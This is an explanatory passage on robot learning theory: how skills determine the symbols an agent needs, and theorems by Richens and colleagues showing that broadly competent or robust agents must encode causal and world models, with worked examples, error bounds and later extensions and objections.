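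The robot needs to know only whether it is holding the key, whether the door is locked and whether the door is open. From these three facts it can tell that picking up the key, unlocking the door and pushing it will work in that order, and that trying to unlock the door before picking up the key will not. It doesn't need to know the colour of the door or the metal of the key.

Now an engineer adds an electromagnet that can lift a steel key off the hook but not a brass one. The robot could treat the two kinds of key as interchangeable before, but it has to distinguish them to judge plans that use the magnet. A skill's effect can also make a new distinction necessary. If the robot learns to post the key through a letterbox, the key can be somewhere other than its gripper or the hook, so the robot has to keep track of a third place. Konidaris (2015) notes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies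 Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that adding skills must result in a new representation.

New goals have the same effect. In the 2018 paper, a goal counts as an extra skill that the agent can start only after reaching the goal. A robot that packs eggs therefore doesn't need to tell brown ones from white ones until someone asks it to sort them by colour.

The theorem also suggests when a concept should still work after a change of body. Konidaris and colleagues compare a robot fetching a key in a small grid, in a larger grid and in a real room. If all three versions have the same skills, the same four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning, although the real robot needs much more complicated tests to check them. But a new body often changes the precondition sets. For Adolph's infants, the set of safe gaps differed between postures, and knowing the set for one posture did not tell them the set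 for the other.

Konidaris and colleagues also had a real robot learn its symbols from its joint angles, its position on a map and three-dimensional scans. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which had to be true before the robot could pick up a bottle inside. People supplied the skills, so the experiment shows that a robot can find the right distinctions for a given set of skills, but not that it can find the skills themselves.

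### Symbols for more than one task

Symbols that refer to fixed positions in one building may be useless in another. Steven James, Benjamin Rosman and Konidaris later had agents learn symbols defined from the agent's own point of view, so that "facing a door" means the same thing in any building. The agent still has to learn each new building's layout, such as which door leads where. Further work attached symbols to types of object, so that what an agent learns about opening one door can apply to others.

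An agent can also have symbols before it learns skills. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), the agent starts with symbols such as "hand empty" and learns skills that make particular symbols true. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) first extracts symbols from demonstrations, then uses them to learn skills. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes what symbols a set of skills requires but not which an agent has to learn first. In Konidaris's 2015 proposal, the agent repeatedly uses its skills to form symbols and then learns new skills in the simpler world that the symbols describe.

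### Causal models and changed surroundings

Most policies that control robots don't plan with explicit symbols. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what any agent, whatever its design, must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when someone unplugs a fridge. An agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best it could expect.

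Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough set of interventions, its policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. With no regret the model is exact. With a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may leave out weak causal links. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its reward directly, and not by changing the environment.
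- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well after any local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and after any random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must know at least as much.

The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the reward but never changes its average.

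The proof relies on finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a robot has to say whether the milk in a sealed carton is fresh or spoiled, and earns a point for the right answer. A researcher wants to find *p*, the probability that milk spoils overnight with the fridge off. She tells the robot that the fridge was off all night with probability *q*, and that otherwise someone has just put in fresh milk. The probability that the milk is spoiled is then *qp*, so the best answer changes from "fresh" to "spoiled" as *qp* passes 0.5. If the robot changes its answer at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

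She can repeat this with the fridge on, using spoiled milk as the alternative if the probability is below a half. If the two probabilities differ, the fridge affects the milk. The proof extends this method to every variable that influences the reward, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

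Some training data therefore can't produce a robust agent, however much of it there is. If the data fit two causal models equally well, and the agent has no other basis for choosing between them, the agent can't be reliable under interventions that distinguish them. Recordings in which each camera angle appears with only one task cause a similar problem.

The assumption that decisions don't change the environment fits a program that diagnoses patients, but not a robot. When a robot opens a drawer, it changes what it can reach next. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that the theorem can be extended to agents that act on the world.

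### How to extract a world model from an agent's choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations. Robots called Didabots, for example, gathered foam cubes without such representations, by turning away from obstacles. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent must have a world model if it reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

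Here, a world model is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. An agent may also receive an either-or goal, which it can achieve in more than one way. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

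Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a push opens a sticky door, and the robot also has two buttons, A and B. She gives it this choice:

- Press A, then push the door 50 times, with the door opening at most *k* times.
- Press B, then push the door 50 times, with the door opening more than *k* times.

The door has to be closed again before each push. The robot is more likely to succeed by choosing B when *k* is small and A when *k* is large. The researcher asks about each value of *k* from 0 to 50 and records only which button the robot would press first. If the door opens 80 per cent of the time, a perfect agent switches from B to A at *k* = 40, and dividing 40 by 50 gives the correct probability, 0.8. Repeating this for every other state, action and outcome gives her a complete world model without looking inside the network.

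An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. But it can't be far off, because it would then be choosing an option with a much lower chance of success than the other, which its failure rate rules out. This leads to a limit on the error of the estimate *P̂*:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the door opens 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most 0.19 at a depth of 11, which allows five pushes, and at most 0.06 at a depth of 101, which allows the 50 pushes in the example. Halving this limit takes about four times the depth. Even an agent with a δ of 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough, since its error limit at a depth of 901 is also 0.06.

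The limit is less useful for rare events. Suppose the door jams on one push in 1,000. With a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.005, which is nearly five times the true probability. The agent could treat jamming as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This matters when the rare event is dangerous, such as a robot dropping a knife.

Richens and colleagues proved that the result does not hold for agents concerned only with the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices set no useful limit on these probabilities. To open the door with its next push, it only has to know which way of pushing is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. An agent choosing between two outcomes of 50 pushes, however, needs to know roughly how often the door opens.

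### Whether real agents meet the assumptions

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state of the world. Hill's agent nearly did in the grid it saw from above, but real robots do not.

The competence requirement is harder to meet. If the agent always fails at just one of the goals used in the proof, δ rises to 1 and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Small losses also accumulate over long goals. If the losses on each subgoal are independent, the agent needs about 99.9 per cent of the best possible success rate on each of 101 subgoals to keep δ at 0.1. Robots are normally tested on much shorter tasks. π0.7's bagel-toasting task had seven scored steps, and even an agent with a δ of 0.2 on every goal up to that depth could be wrong by 0.26 about the probability that a door opens, when the true probability is 0.8.

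Richens and colleagues tested agents that break this assumption, training them in a random simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted models was low and shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice to recover an accurate model, though the world was tiny and the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

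The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other by its own actions, because the method relies on repeated attempts. A robot can reopen a drawer, but it can't restore a broken egg. The probabilities must stay fixed too, but they can change as an infant grows or a motor overheats.

None of these results covers a change of body. Replacing a robot's gripper changes which actions the robot can take and what they do, so a model extracted from the old policy describes the old gripper. The 2024 theorem covers only changes to the environment, and Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude those that affect the agent's decision.

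### Extensions and objections

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that choose at random. An agent that chooses at random must still learn about its environment, provided δ is below a half. This condition is needed because an agent could toss a coin between A and B without knowing anything about the door. It would pick the better option half the time, so its chance of success would be at least half the best possible. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

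Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They proved that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent without memory fails to meet the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't refute the original theorem, which requires competence only up to a fixed depth. But such an agent can't keep the same δ as its goals get deeper, so we can't assume that its model becomes arbitrarily accurate.

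Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. For example, an agent that shops online may need an accurate model of the login page and none of the advertisements. The table compares the error limits when *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1:

| Result | What it assumes about the agent | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | It never chooses at random, and it is competent at goals about every transition | 0.19 | 0.06 |
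| Cifuentes | It may choose at random | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Lu and colleagues | It never chooses at random, and it is competent at goals about one transition | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Lu and colleagues' limit is tighter than the original for short goals, which a robot might manage. But it includes a term that doesn't shrink with depth, so with these values the original limit is tighter beyond a depth of about 800. Their basic algorithm also needs the true probability to issue a certificate, so it is better suited to checking an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

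Researchers also dispute what the theorem implies for how developers should build agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, to support training language models to predict what an environment will do next. But the theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including one that never trained on prediction, so it doesn't show that developers need to build a separate world model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes current language-model agents as having partial world models scattered across prompts, network weights, tools and control code, where they are hard to inspect or update. An agent could have this problem even if it meets the theorem's conditions.

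### From broad competence to robust concepts

Together these results suggest an argument that broad competence leads to robust concepts. The policy of an agent that achieves a wide range of goals must encode how its world works, and that knowledge is, in principle, enough to work out how to achieve any other goal in that world. Richens and colleagues add that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so training on a few well-chosen tasks might give an agent the knowledge it needs for many others.

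The argument has a gap, because an agent may encode knowledge without using it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In π0.5, for example, attention moved to a wine bottle's new position, but the model's memory of the old position often controlled the arm.

Handling new goals also requires less knowledge than handling new surroundings. Suppose an oven's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always rise together. An agent that receives new goals in the same kitchen only has to know that the two rise together. If someone heats the thermometer with a match, the agent needs to know that the oven's heat affects the reading and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues show that success with new goals doesn't guarantee this kind of causal knowledge, so an agent could meet every goal in their proof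 and still fail when someone changes the kitchen.

The 2024 theorem guarantees that an agent has causal knowledge, but it assumes that the agent already copes with a very wide range of changes. Researchers therefore can't use it to predict robustness from success in familiar conditions. It is most useful in practice when they find that an agent lacks some piece of causal knowledge, because they can then conclude that certain changes will make it fail.

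Either-or choices could also help test whether an agent updates its knowledge when its body changes. A robot could choose between opening a stiff jar within *k* tries and fetching a person to open it. The smallest *k* at which it chooses to open the jar itself would indicate the grip strength encoded in its policy. Researchers could then fit a weaker gripper, let the robot practise with it on other objects, and repeat the test. If the smallest *k* stayed the same, the policy would still encode the old gripper's strength.
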